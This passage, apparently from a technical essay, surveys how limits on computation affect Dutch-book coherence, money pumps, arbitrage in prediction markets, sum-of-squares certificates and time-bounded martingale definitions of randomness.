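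Pennock and Wellman (2000), in *Compact Securities Markets for Pareto Optimal Reallocation of Risk*, found a similar obstacle in markets organized as Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how events depend on one another. The existing prices in such a market can imply the correct price for a new ticket. An observer who works out that price can profit if the ticket is mispriced, but a method that always found it could also solve a #P-complete problem.

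Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016), in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, tested whether software could handle such a market in practice. They used data from a play-money market that Yahoo! ran on the 2010 NCAA basketball tournament. The tournament's 63 games had 2⁶³ possible outcomes, or about 9 × 10¹⁸, and the data covered about 88,000 trades in 5,000 kinds of ticket.

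Kroer and colleagues' market maker first prices some related bets separately, which is fast but can make the prices incoherent. For example, Duke and Cornell could not both win five games, because they would have met in the fifth round, but separate markets might price "Duke wins at least five" at 60 cents and "Cornell wins at least five" at 50 cents. The program then searches for the trade with the largest guaranteed profit against its own prices and makes it before anyone else can. The researchers wanted traders to earn money by supplying information rather than by doing computations the market maker had skipped.

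In this market each purchase raises the price of the next ticket, so the guaranteed profit has a maximum even without a limit on stakes. This maximum equals the distance to the nearest coherent prices by a different measure, the Bregman divergence, which reflects how prices respond to trades. To find the best trade, the program repeatedly calls an integer-programming solver (software that optimizes over whole-number choices), which returns a single tournament outcome each time. The operator can interrupt the solver if it gets stuck. An early interruption leaves the prices unchanged, and a later one still yields a trade that cannot lose money.

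The solver could quickly work out which bets the completed games had already settled, even at the largest problem sizes. The full search was sometimes too slow, but once it became fast enough to use, it produced more accurate prices than a quicker method that only corrected violations of a fixed list of rules. An agent therefore cannot rely on NP-hardness to protect a particular set of prices, because the exploiter may face an easy case.

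### Arbitrage by a limited class of traders

A definition of safety from every exploiter with limited computation has to cover whole strategies and an unlimited supply of questions. MacFie does this with a market in which each string x of zeros and ones encodes a question. A seller sets a price f(x) for a ticket on x, which eventually pays F(x). If the questions are about satisfiability, F(x) is 1 when x encodes a satisfiable formula and 0 otherwise. A buyer with strategy g buys g(x) tickets on each x, where a negative number means a sale. The buyer's gain on strings of length n, written bₙ(g), is the sum of g(x) × (F(x) − f(x)) over those strings.

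The prices admit arbitrage from a class of strategies if some strategy in the class makes no loss at any length and makes a gain at infinitely many lengths. The class might contain every strategy a computer can carry out in polynomial time. MacFie suggests also limiting the number of different tickets and the quantities to polynomial growth. A looser version ignores negligible amounts, so the buyer must make substantial gains at infinitely many lengths but may make substantial losses at only finitely many.

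Unlike a Dutch book, this strategy only has to profit given the true answers, not in every possible world. But it has to keep finding profitable trades on new questions with limited computation.

MacFie writes that current complexity theory does not settle whether a seller can avoid this kind of arbitrage. The closest result concerns satisfiability and comes from a 2007 theorem by Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma, who showed that if no fast method solves every case, it is easy to find cases where any given fast method fails. MacFie concludes that, unless P = NP, for any prices computable in polynomial time there is a polynomial-time strategy that gains more than some fixed amount at infinitely many lengths. This falls short of the definition of arbitrage, which also restricts losses at the other lengths. The strategy might lose at those lengths, and the buyer might not know which they are.

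MacFie's two-period market also leaves out real traders' option to spend longer computing an answer or wait for new information. Someone must eventually compute F(x) to settle the bets, which may take far longer than either side had for trading.

### Cycles in preferences

To confirm a money pump, an exploiter only has to check that the agent prefers each trade, because there are no alternative worlds to rule out. Finding a pump is also quick if the agent's preferences come as a list. The list can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each option to every option the agent likes better. A standard search along the arrows finds a cycle, or shows that there is none, in a number of steps proportional to the number of options plus arrows. A thousand options have about 500,000 pairs, which a computer can search in well under a second. If the agent has a strict preference between every two options,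 the exploiter only has to look for cycles of three, because any longer cycle implies that a cycle of three exists.

The search can become hard when a rule generates the preferences and there are too many options to list. As an illustration, take a formula with n basic sentences and let each option be a pair (x, i). The first part, x, is a string of n zeros and ones that makes each basic sentence false or true, and i is 0, 1 or 2. With 300 basic sentences there are about 6 × 10⁹⁰ options. The agent compares them as follows:

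- If two options have different strings, it prefers the one whose string is larger as a binary number.
- If they have the same string, it normally prefers the larger i.
- If the shared string satisfies the formula, the three options form a cycle: the agent prefers (x, 1) to (x, 0), (x, 2) to (x, 1), and (x, 0) to (x, 2).

The agent can compare any two options quickly, because it is easy to check whether a string satisfies the formula. Suppose it starts at the bottom, with a string of zeros that does not satisfy the formula, and will pay a penny for any exchange it prefers. It never trades down to a smaller string, so a series of trades can return to an earlier option only if the string stays the same throughout and satisfies the formula. Anyone who pumps the agent has therefore found a string that satisfies the formula. Anyone who knows such a string x can move the agent up to (x, 0) and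 then charge it three pennies per cycle indefinitely.

No polynomial-time exploiter can find the money pump for every satisfiable formula unless P = NP. The agent's preferences are still cyclic, and someone who built the formula around a known solution could exploit them immediately. The agent could protect itself with little computation by testing the string whenever it received an offer and refusing to trade within a cycle.

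### Money pumps in purchase data

Economists usually have to infer preferences from what people buy. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another was no more expensive, economists infer that the shopper prefers the first. A series of purchases can then reveal a cycle of preferences. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) proposed measuring the cycle's severity by the money an arbitrageur could extract from the shopper. Their money pump index divides this amount by what the shopper spent on the purchases in the cycle.

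Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives the example of a shopper who buys one bundle for $11 when a second would have cost $8. At later prices, the shopper buys the second for $9 when the first would have cost $7. An arbitrageur could buy each bundle at the lower price and resell it to the shopper at the higher one, making $4 on the first and $1 on the second. The profit is $5 on purchases of $20, so the money pump index is 25 per cent. Kader then adds a third purchase, which creates two more cycles with indices of 12.5 and 20 per cent. Across the three cycles, the mean index is about 19.2 per cent and the median is 20 per cent.

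Echenique and colleagues applied the index to supermarket records of food purchases by 494 American households between 1991 and 1993. Of these households, 396 had at least one cycle. The index was typically about 6 per cent of spending, or $12.80 for a household with the average monthly food bill of $213. Errors in the recorded prices could account for cycles of this size, so the economists could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational. Their arbitrageur is fictional, and they take no position on whether real ones would drive such shoppers out of the market.

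The result that exploitability equals distance has a counterpart for the index. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) links the total amount an arbitrageur can pump from a consumer to the amount the consumer wastes by failing to maximize a consistent utility function. The arbitrageur can also use a series of trades in which some steps lose money, as long as the whole series makes a profit.

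With 26 purchases per household, there are about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, far too many to examine one by one. In a comment on the 2011 article, Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013) showed that computing the mean or median index over all of a household's cycles is NP-hard, but that the maximum and minimum can be computed in polynomial time. Kader has since devised a way to estimate the mean and median from random samples of cycles. Across the 396 households, the estimated means averaged 6.07 per cent, compared with 6.10 per cent when only cycles of up to four purchases are counted. The method works well because most cycles in these data are short, but it could need an impractically large sample if all the cycles were long.

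The versions of the index that are hard to compute matter to an economist who wants to summarize how inconsistent a household is. An exploiter would instead look for the most profitable cycle, which is easy to find. In these data, that cycle was worth on average 9.4 per cent of what the household spent on the purchases in it.

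## Coherence checked only to a fixed depth of reasoning

Suppose an agent prices three tickets at £1 each. One pays £1 if events A and B differ, meaning exactly one of them happens. A second pays £1 if B and C differ, and the third pays £1 if A and C differ. They cannot all pay, because if A differs from B and B differs from C, then A and C either both happen or both don't. An exploiter who sells the agent all three tickets collects £3 and pays out at most £2.

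An exploiter limited to two of the tickets cannot make a Dutch book. If only B happens, "A and B differ" and "B and C differ" both pay, and £1 was the right price for each. The same goes for the other pairs. The agent is therefore coherent on any two tickets but not on all three. A weaker standard of coherence can allow this by requiring consistency only within groups of claims small enough to check with little computation.

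### Books of at most k tickets

Dragonevskiy's test limits the exploiter to books on at most k sentences linked by a rule of inference, which gives a series of such standards, one for each k. Level 2 includes books on a sentence and its negation, or on two paraphrases of one claim. Level 3 adds rules such as transitivity and modus ponens (inferring q from p and "if p then q"). In the example, the largest guaranteed profit per ticket is zero at level 2 and 33.3p at level 3.

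Resisting every exploiter at level k is equivalent to local consistency. This means that for each permitted group of at most k sentences, some probability distribution over the group's possible patterns of true and false matches the agent's prices. The proof goes as follows:

1. A book's profit depends only on the sentences in it. The exploiter can ignore the rest of the world and consider at most 2ᵏ patterns.
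2. Exploitability equals distance from coherence for the group on its own, just as it does for a full list of prices. The guaranteed profit is therefore zero only if a suitable distribution exists.
3. The exploiter chooses the most profitable group. It therefore makes nothing at level k only if every group has a suitable distribution.

The distributions for different groups may not all come from a single distribution over whole worlds. In the example, the distribution for each pair of tickets makes it certain that both pay, but no distribution over whole worlds makes it certain that all three pay. This weaker requirement, which computer scientists call a relaxation, allows every coherent list of prices and some incoherent ones.

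For any fixed k, a computer can check local consistency in polynomial time. A thousand sentences have about 167 million groups of three or fewer, and each group needs only a small linear program with at most eight patterns of truth values. The number of groups grows roughly as the kth power of the number of sentences, so at k = 10 there are about 2.6 × 10²³. When k equals the number of sentences, one group contains them all, and the check becomes the NP-complete problem of full coherence.

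The polynomial bound also holds only if the possible patterns are known. Detecting that one long sentence is a contradiction can take an enormous amount of computation, even though a Dutch book on it needs only one ticket. Dragonevskiy avoids this by allowing only groups where the rule of inference itself supplies the patterns.

No fixed level detects every mistake. For example, suppose 101 events are arranged in a ring, and for each neighboring pair the agent pays £1 for a ticket that returns £1 if exactly one of the two events happens. Any 100 of these tickets can pay out together, but all 101 cannot, because the events would have to alternate around a ring with an odd number of places. The agent therefore passes at level 100 but fails at level 101, where the exploiter makes at least £1, or about a penny per ticket.

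An exploiter limited to small Dutch books can still constrain the price of a long argument's conclusion if the agent prices every line of the argument. Dragonevskiy extends a theorem by the philosopher Ernest Adams, which shows that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Suppose a derivation starts from a sentence priced at £1 and takes 100 steps, each using one further premise priced at 99.9p. The exploiter can then use three-ticket books to force the agent to price the conclusion at 90p or more. After 1,000 steps, these books no longer force any price above zero. If the agent has not priced the intermediate lines, no three-ticket book connects the starting sentence to the conclusion.

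Even partial coherence makes an agent more accurate. The Brier score measures inaccuracy as the sum of squared differences between prices and truth values. If the agent in the opening example lowers each price to 66.7p, its score falls from 1 to 0.67 when two tickets pay, and from 3 to 1.33 when none do. Dragonevskiy proves that moving to the nearest locally consistent prices lowers the score in every world, at any level of the ladder. The locally consistent prices form a convex set that contains every world, so moving to the nearest point in it brings the agent closer to all of them.

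Instead of counting the tickets in a book, Baldi and Hosni (2022), in *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability*, measure depth by how many times a reasoner must split a problem into cases. They use a puzzle in which Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not, and the question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. Over 80 per cent of people get this wrong, mostly by answering that there isn't enough information. A single split, on whether Anne is married, shows that the answer is yes. If she is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried, and if she is not, Jack, who is married, is looking at her.

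At depth k, Baldi and Hosni's reasoner may nest at most k case splits, each supposing first that an event happens and then that it does not. The reasoner's degrees of belief can break the addition law of probability, but they approach ordinary probabilities as k grows, and under some restrictions a computer can work with them in polynomial time at each depth. A small depth can be enough to find a mistake even when the Dutch book against it has to be large. For the ring of 101 events, one split is enough. If the first event happens, the second does not, and so on around the ring to a contradiction, and the same reasoning works if the first event does not happen.

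### Payoffs with a proof that they never lose

Bets can also depend on unknown quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature, which have infinitely many possible values. *Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality* (Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues, 2017) starts from a classical theory of such bets, called gambles. A coherent agent accepts every gamble that never loses and refuses every gamble that always loses. It also accepts any sum or positive multiple of gambles it accepts. Gambles that never lose can be hard to recognize. If the payoff is a polynomial in several unknowns, deciding whether it can ever fall below zero is NP-hard in general.

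Benavoli and colleagues therefore require an agent to accept a gamble only if a polynomial-time method can certify that it never loses. One such certificate is a way of writing the payoff as a sum of squares. Take a gamble that pays

4x₁⁴ + 4x₁³x₂ − 3x₁²x₂² + 5x₂⁴.

It is not obvious whether this can be negative, but it equals

(2x₁² − 2x₂² + x₁x₂)² + (x₂² + 2x₁x₂)².

Squares of real numbers are never negative, so the gamble never loses.

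A computer can search for certificates of this kind by arranging the polynomial's coefficients in a square table, with a row and a column for each of x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². More than one table gives the same polynomial, because x₁² times x₂² equals the square of x₁x₂. The polynomial is a sum of squares if and only if at least one of these tables is positive semidefinite, which means that multiplying each entry by its row and column labels and adding the results never gives a negative total, whatever numbers replace the labels. Semidefinite programming can find such a table efficiently if one exists.

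Some polynomials are never negative but have no certificate of this kind. One example is

x₁²x₂²(x₁² + x₂² − 1) + 1.

The part before the final 1 is negative only when x₁² + x₂² is less than 1. In that case x₁², x₂² and 1 − x₁² − x₂² are three positive numbers that add up to 1, so their product is at most 1/27. The polynomial therefore never falls below 26/27.

If this polynomial were a sum of squares, comparing powers shows that each squared expression could contain only a constant and multiples of x₁x₂, x₁²x₂ and x₁x₂². The x₁²x₂² term in the total would then come only from squaring the multiples of x₁x₂, so its coefficient could not be negative, but it is −1.

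An agent that meets the bounded standard may refuse this gamble, even though it always pays at least 26/27, and may accept the opposite side, which always loses at least that much. In *Computational Complexity and the Nature of Quantum Mechanics*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2019) construct an agent that passes every sum-of-squares test for polynomials of this degree but values the losing side at +31. An exploiter who knows the argument about 1/27 can take the agent's money, but one who relies on sums of squares cannot prove that the bet is safe.

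### Bernstein's socks

The choice of certificate affects which mistakes an agent can make. In *Bernstein's socks and polynomial-time provable coherence*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2019) use a simpler certificate in a thought experiment about two coins. The title refers to the Bernstein polynomials, on which the certificate relies, and to an essay by the physicist John Bell about his colleague Bertlmann. Bertlmann always wore socks of different colors, so anyone who saw that one was pink knew that the other wasn't.

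The two coins can land HH, HT, TH or TT, with unknown probabilities that add up to 1. A payoff counts as certified if it is a sum of products of two of these probabilities, with no negative coefficients. Linear programming can check this in polynomial time.

Let l be the left coin's chance of heads and r the right coin's. Benavoli and colleagues describe an agent that passes the test while assigning an average of 1/2 to both l and r, 1/3 to both l² and r², and 1/2 to l × r. The average of (l − r)² is then 1/3 − 1 + 1/3 = −1/3, but a square cannot have a negative average. The simple certificate does not expose the mistake because (l − r)² has a negative coefficient when written out in the four chances. A sum-of-squares test would expose it immediately.

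The agent can lose money as a result. For example, a gamble that pays −(l − r)² − l(1 − l) − 0.1 pounds always loses at least 10p, because neither (l − r)² nor l(1 − l) can be negative, but the agent values it at +6.7p.

The agent is also certain that the two tosses will match. If the left coin lands heads, the agent's probability of heads on the right coin becomes the average of l × r divided by the average of l, which is 1. If the left coin lands tails, that probability becomes 0. Under a probability distribution, this certainty would require the coins to be either both double-headed or both double-tailed. But l would then always be 0 or 1, and l² would average 1/2 instead of the agent's 1/3. So no probability distribution over the coins' chances fits the agent's expectations.

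More elaborate certificates reduce such errors. For example, the polynomial a² − ab + b², where a and b are two of the chances, is never negative, but products of two factors prove only that it is at least −0.5. Allowing more factors brings this lower bound as close to zero as one likes, but never all the way.

### A proposal about quantum mechanics

Quantum theory predicts correlations between separated particles, called entanglement, that resemble those of the coins. Benavoli and colleagues propose that entanglement has the same origin as the coins' correlations. They start by postulating that a theory must be logically consistent and that a computer must be able to carry out its inferences in polynomial time.

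In Benavoli and colleagues' model, a matrix determines the payoff of each gamble on a quantum system. With one particle, a simple test of the matrix shows whether the gamble can lose. With two or more, deciding this is NP-hard, so the model keeps the simple test and lets an agent ignore losses that the test does not reveal. The possible beliefs of such an agent correspond to density matrices, the standard description of quantum states. A state is entangled exactly when an agent with the corresponding beliefs is open to a Dutch book by classical standards. In one example, the agent assigns a value of +1 to a gamble that never pays more than zero, whatever definite properties the two particles have. The correspondence also explains the known result that recognizing entangled states is NP-hard.

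One well-known experiment combines four measurements into a quantity whose average cannot exceed 2 if the particles have definite properties and cannot influence each other at a distance. Quantum theory allows an average of up to 2√2, or about 2.83, and experiments agree with quantum theory. An exploiter with unlimited computation who bet on the classical limit of 2 would therefore lose money to the supposedly incoherent agent. Benavoli and colleagues reply that the paradox disappears if computation is more fundamental than classical physics, but this does not explain why the experimental results that settle the bets should depend on what a computer can prove in polynomial time.

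Quantum inferences are also probably not efficient in the relevant sense. The computation is polynomial in the size of the matrix, but the matrix grows exponentially with the number of particles. Fifty particles with two basic states each need a matrix with about 10¹⁵ rows. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of mathematical results by an OpenAI model, lists a proof that a problem about the energy of charged particles is QMA-hard, or at least as hard as every problem in a quantum counterpart of NP.

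The two postulates do not single out quantum theory either. The coins and the polynomial valued at 31 use other certificates and produce the same kind of entanglement. To arrive at quantum theory, Benavoli and colleagues also have to take from it the kind of matrix that describes a measurement.

They also mislabel P ≠ NP as the "Exponential Time Hypothesis", which normally refers to a stronger claim about how long satisfiability takes to solve. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that OpenAI's models disproved the stronger claim in October 2026. The argument about quantum theory needs only P ≠ NP.

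### How close cheap checks can come to full coherence

Sums of squares can also bound the payout on tickets like those in the opening example. Count each event as +1 if it happens and −1 if it does not, and let S be the total for n events. If the agent holds a ticket on every pair, each paying £1 if exactly one of the two events happens, it receives (n² − S²)/4 pounds. Since S² is never negative, the payout is at most n²/4 pounds.

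Suppose the agent prices all 45 tickets on ten events at 66.7p each. No book of three tickets guarantees a profit, because three tickets on the same three events are coherent at this price, and any other three can win or lose in any combination. But an exploiter who sells all 45 collects £30 and pays out at most £25, and the single square S² is enough to prove the £25 limit.

With only three events, the square gives an upper bound of £2.25 on the payout, but the true maximum is £2. An agent that prices these three tickets at 75p each therefore passes the sum-of-squares test but loses 25p to a three-ticket book. Each test detects a mistake that the other misses, and a polynomial-time exploiter can use both.

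If the agent prices tickets on only some of the pairs, finding the largest number that can pay out together is the Max-Cut problem. Michel Goemans and David Williamson showed in the 1990s that semidefinite programming gives an upper limit on this number, and that the true maximum is at least 87.8 per cent of the limit. If the limit is 1,000 tickets, an exploiter who can sell the whole set for more than £1,000 is certain to profit. At £900, the exploiter can't tell from the limit whether a profit is certain, because the true maximum could be 880 or 950.

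The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a proof that approximating Max-Cut within any fixed factor better than Goemans and Williamson's is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can always do so unless P = NP. OpenAI published it in October 2026 alongside a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that the conjecture also makes it NP-hard, for many optimization problems, to find an approximation even slightly better than semidefinite programming provides.

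The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of a fixed number of values. Every constraint links two variables, and the value of one determines the value the other must have. If there are only two values, "A and B differ" is such a constraint. The theorem implies that, if the variables can take enough values, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where at least 99 per cent of the constraints can be satisfied at once from puzzles where at most 1 per cent can.

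Suppose an agent will pay 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if a given constraint holds, and an exploiter sells it one ticket for every constraint in a set. If at most 1 per cent of the constraints can hold together, the exploiter makes an average of at least 49p per ticket in every world. If 99 per cent can hold together, the exploiter may lose an average of 49p per ticket. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always distinguish the two cases.

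The gap in Max-Cut remains at any higher fixed level of the ladder, and also if the check allows longer sum-of-squares certificates up to some fixed length. All these checks take polynomial time, so if P ≠ NP, each has worst cases where an agent passes but overpays by nearly as much as Goemans and Williamson's figure allows. An exploiter who sells such an agent every ticket keeps about 12p of each pound it collects. The exploiter can know in advance that the book is safe only if it has more computation than the check used or private information about how many tickets can pay.

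## Time-limited betting strategies as a definition of randomness

An exploiter that trades repeatedly can learn from earlier results, and may profit from an agent even if the agent's prices allow no Dutch book. Suppose an endless sequence of zeros and ones appears one bit at a time. Before each bit, the agent is willing to buy or sell, for 50p, a ticket that pays £1 if the bit is 1. These prices are coherent because they are the right prices for a fair coin. But if the sequence runs 10101010…, an exploiter that notices the pattern can double its money every round.

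The agent's price is harder to fault if no trader can find a pattern in the time available. Complexity theorists use this idea to define randomness. They call a sequence random relative to a time limit if no betting strategy that runs within that limit can make unlimited money on it.

### Martingales

A strategy determines the trader's capital after every possible run of bits. Let d(w) be the capital after the string of bits w, and let w0 and w1 be w followed by a 0 or a 1. The trader starts with £1 and can never stake more than it has, so d(w) is never negative. At even odds, the trader gains as much from a correct bet as it loses from a wrong one, so

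d(w) = (d(w0) + d(w1))/2.

A martingale is any nonnegative function that obeys this averaging rule. It succeeds on a sequence if the capital grows without bound as the sequence continues.

Suppose 75 per cent of the bits are ones and the trader stakes half its capital on 1 every round. Each 1 multiplies the capital by 1.5 and each 0 multiplies it by 0.5. In the long run the capital grows by a factor of about 1.14 per round (1.5^0.75 × 0.5^0.25). After 100 rounds with 75 ones, an initial £1 has become about £480,000. Staking everything would double the capital on each 1 but lose it all on the first 0. If only half the bits are ones, staking half the capital shrinks it by about 13 per cent a round, but the trader never loses more than its original £1.

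Gamblers had long used the word "martingale" for doubling the stake after every loss. The ban on debt makes this system unreliable. Because of the averaging rule, if a fair coin produces the bits, a trader has at most one chance in a thousand of ever multiplying its capital by a thousand.

*Resource-Bounded Measure* (Lutz, 2011) gives a version of the averaging rule for uneven odds. If the agent in the example had priced each ticket on 1 at 75p, the trader that stakes half its capital would have lost about 6 per cent a round.

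### From Ville to Lutz

*On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009) begins with the applied mathematician Richard von Mises. In 1919 he proposed that the share of ones in a random sequence should settle at some limit, and at the same limit in any subsequence picked out by a rule that looks only at earlier bits. The sequence 101010… fails because the rule "take every other bit" can select only ones. In the 1930s Abraham Wald proved that for any finite or infinite list of such rules, some sequences pass them all.

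The French mathematician Jean Ville found a weakness in this definition. Whatever rules are on the list, some sequence passes them all even though its ones never fall behind its zeros. A fair coin produces such a sequence with probability zero. A trader who starts with £1 and bets £1 on a one every round never drops below £1 on this sequence, because it always has £1 plus the excess of ones over zeros. It succeeds if that excess grows without limit. In his 1939 book, Ville replaced the rules with martingales. He proved that for every property with probability zero, some martingale succeeds on all the sequences that have it.

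Ville's martingales do not have to be computable. This is a problem for a definition of randomness because, for any sequence, some martingale succeeds by staking everything on the correct bit each time. Around 1970 the German mathematician Claus-Peter Schnorr, who had not read Ville's book, studied computable martingales, and this work culminated in his 1971 book. *Closure of Resource-Bounded Randomness Notions Under Polynomial Time Permutations* (Nies and Stephan, 2017) reports that he also briefly introduced a polynomial-time version. From 1992 Lutz developed the time-limited version into a theory called resource-bounded measure.

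A sequence is polynomial-time random if no martingale computable in time polynomial in the length of its input succeeds on it. The binary digits of pi are not polynomial-time random, although they look random. A computer can calculate the first n of them in time polynomial in n, so a trader can stake everything on the next digit and be right every time.

### A sequence on which every fast trader fails

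Polynomial-time random sequences exist, and a computer can generate one if it has slightly more time than the traders. The construction combines all the traders into one:

1. Each strategy is a finite program, so we can list the polynomial-time martingales as M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, each starting with £1.
2. Divide £1 among them, with 50p for the first, 25p for the second, 12.5p for the third and so on. Their combined capital is L(w) = M₁(w)/2 + M₂(w)/4 + M₃(w)/8 + …, which obeys the averaging rule because each part does.
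3. Build the sequence one bit at a time. Since L(w) is the average of L(w0) and L(w1), at least one of these is no larger than L(w). Choose the corresponding bit.
4. The combined capital then never exceeds £1. No trader's share can exceed the total, so M₁ never has more than £2, M₂ never more than £4, and Mᵢ never more than £2ⁱ. None of them succeeds.

For example, suppose there are only three traders. The first has 50p and stakes half of it on 1. The second has 25p and stakes it all on 0, and the third has 25p and stakes half of it on 0. They would have 87.5p between them after a 1 and 112.5p after a 0, so the next bit is 1.

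A computer cannot directly add up the capital of infinitely many traders, so each trader starts betting only once there is enough time to simulate it. Nies and Stephan note that any reasonable time limit that grows faster than every polynomial, such as n^(log n), is then sufficient.

A trader with somewhat more time than this can repeat the construction, work out each bit in advance and stake everything on it. It doubles its money every round, so £1 becomes more than £1 million in 20 rounds. The extra time may be large in practice. With logarithms to base 2, n^(log n) is about 10³⁰ steps when n is 1,000. The slower-growing limit n^(log log n) also works, and is about 9 billion steps for the same n.

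The same method works for larger time limits. Nies and Stephan use a sequence on which every trader with time 2⁴ⁿ fails, though a computer can generate it in time 2⁵ⁿ. An agent that sells tickets at 50p can therefore be safe from every trader within one time limit but lose every round to a trader with enough time to generate the sequence. The logical induction algorithm also uses a weighted sum of traders, but its traders bet on logical sentences, and the algorithm chooses prices instead of bits.

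### How success differs from a Dutch book

A successful martingale resembles a Dutch book in that the exploiter trades at the agent's own prices and can lose no more than its starting capital. The exploiter's possible winnings have no limit.

But a Dutch book makes a profit in every world from a single set of bets, whereas a martingale succeeds only on certain sequences. A martingale's average capital over all 2ⁿ strings of n bits equals its starting capital, so gains on some strings are offset by losses on others, and it cannot guarantee a profit by any given round. The trader who made £480,000 from 75 ones in 100 bits would have lost almost everything if 75 of the bits had been zeros.

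This comparison treats every sequence of bits as a possible world. If worlds must respect arithmetic and a known program generates the bits, only one sequence is possible. The slower trader then has a Dutch book in every round, because it pays 50p for a ticket certain to pay £1. The faster traders face the same prices but cannot work out which ticket to buy.

A strategy can also succeed even if its capital falls after each new peak. Bienvenu and colleagues describe a way to secure the gains. The trader divides its £1 into parts of 50p, 25p, 12.5p and so on, follows the same strategy with each part, and stops betting with a part once it has grown to £1. If the strategy succeeds, every part eventually reaches £1, so the amount set aside grows without limit.

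But the definition sets no deadline, so a trader might wait an astronomically long time for its first £1,000. In *Sub-Computable Bounded Randomness*, Buss, Cenzer and Remmel (2014) require a successful strategy to come with a timetable for when its capital will have reached each power of two, and the timetable must be easy enough to compute. Fewer strategies then count as successful, so more sequences count as random. In one version of the definition, some sequences count as random even though their share of ones never settles at one-half.

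### Classes of problems with measure zero

We can write any yes-or-no problem as a sequence of bits by listing all possible inputs in order of length (the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01 and so on) and, for each input, writing 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A class of problems has measure zero relative to a time limit if a single martingale within that limit succeeds on every problem in the class.

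Without a time limit, a class of problems has measure zero if a fair coin has probability zero of producing any member of the class. The class of all computable problems has measure zero in this sense, so this definition cannot distinguish between classes of computable problems. With a time limit, some of these classes have measure zero and others do not.

Lutz's Measure Conservation Theorem implies that no polynomial-time martingale succeeds on every problem in E, the class of problems solvable in time 2^(cn) for some constant c. The proof again constructs a problem bit by bit so that the trader's capital does not grow, apart from small rounding errors. This problem is in E because the Nth input on the list has only about log N bits, so time polynomial in N is exponential in the input's length.

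By contrast, P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, is a negligible part of E in the sense that it has measure zero. A trader can divide its capital among all the polynomial-time programs and bet each share on one program's answers. The share bet on a correct program doubles every round.

The measure hypothesis states that NP does not have measure zero in EXP, a larger exponential-time class, meaning that NP is not a negligible part of it. This is stronger than P ≠ NP, because NP would have measure zero if it equaled P. Hitchcock and Sekoni (2018), in *Nondeterminisic Sublinear Time Has Measure 0 in P*, show that a similar hypothesis within P is false. They study problems where a program that guesses well can confirm a yes answer after reading only part of the input. Changing the unread bits leaves the answer yes.

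For example, suppose the inputs have 65,536 bits and the program reads at most half of them. If we divide the input into 4,096 blocks of 16 bits, at least one block has eight or more unread bits. After the first yes, the trader splits a small reserve among all the ways to pick eight bits from one block, about 53 million in total. If the program read none of the eight chosen bits, changing them gives 255 other inputs with the answer yes, so the share bet on that choice doubles 255 times. The trader keeps a second reserve to bet that the first 65,536 answers of this length are all no, in case the first yes comes too late.

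### Secret seeds and next-bit prediction

Cryptographers instead define randomness for the output of a pseudorandom generator, a fast program that stretches a short random string, called a seed, into a longer one. In a definition that Buss and colleagues attribute to Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali, the output must pass every polynomial-time statistical test. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that the output passes all these tests if no polynomial-time program that has seen the earlier bits can guess the next one with a probability noticeably above one-half.

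Even a small advantage in prediction can make a trader rich. If its guesses are right 51 per cent of the time and it stakes 2 per cent of its capital each round, the capital grows by 0.02 per cent a round. After 100,000 rounds, £1 becomes about £486 million.

The two definitions protect the agent in different ways. A generator's output is unpredictable only while the seed is secret, because it is quick to compute from the seed. Anyone who knows the seed can double their money every round, much as the bookie who chose the primes can win the factoring bet. The sequence built from the weighted sum of traders depends on no secret, and anyone with enough time can compute it from its public description.

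The cryptographic definition also requires a random seed and covers seeds of increasing length. If the seed is fixed, some polynomial-time trader has it built in and wins from the first round, so the output is not polynomial-time random.

The weighted sum of betting strategies proves that polynomial-time random sequences exist. Pseudorandom generators, by contrast, exist only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, but nobody has proved that one-way functions exist.

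### Choosing the order of the bits

The order of the bits matters because traders have more time in later rounds. If a rearrangement moves the 20th bit to round one million, a trader may have enough time to compute that bit before betting on it. Nies and Stephan prove that if a rearrangement is easy to compute and delays infinitely many bits by more than any polynomial amount, it makes some polynomial-time random sequence predictable.

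Whether rearrangements with only polynomial delays matter depends on unsolved problems. None matter if P = PSPACE, which would mean that every problem solvable with polynomial memory can also be solved in polynomial time. Some matter if BPP, the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time by flipping coins, contains every problem solvable within some longer time limit. Most complexity theorists doubt both conditions.

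To prove the second result, Nies and Stephan build a sequence that alternates random-looking bits with bits that are hard to compute without flipping coins. They then rearrange the sequence so that many random-looking bits come before each hard one. A trader can use those earlier bits as coin flips to compute the hard bit.

In a betting game, the trader chooses which bit to bet on next, based on the bits it has already seen, but cannot bet on the same bit twice. Suppose a sequence contains a 300-digit product followed by its two 150-digit prime factors. A trader that has to bet in that order can compute only the second prime, by dividing the product by the first. A trader that can choose the order looks at both primes first, multiplies them, and then wins on every bit of the product.

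In *Polynomial-Time Random Oracles and Separating Complexity Classes*, Hitchcock, Sekoni and Shafei (2018) say it is an open problem whether betting games are more powerful than martingales in general. They prove that P and NP are different for programs that can look up bits of a sequence as they run, provided no polynomial-time betting game succeeds on that sequence. Their trader simulates a program that supposedly solves a hard problem and reveals each bit when the program looks it up. A trader that had to bet in the standard order might need to prepare for exponentially many possible lookups.

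Hitchcock and colleagues also explain why it would be hard to extend this result to every sequence on which polynomial-time martingales fail. A proof would imply that BPP ≠ EXP, and a counterexample would imply that P ≠ PSPACE.

### Traders that can count

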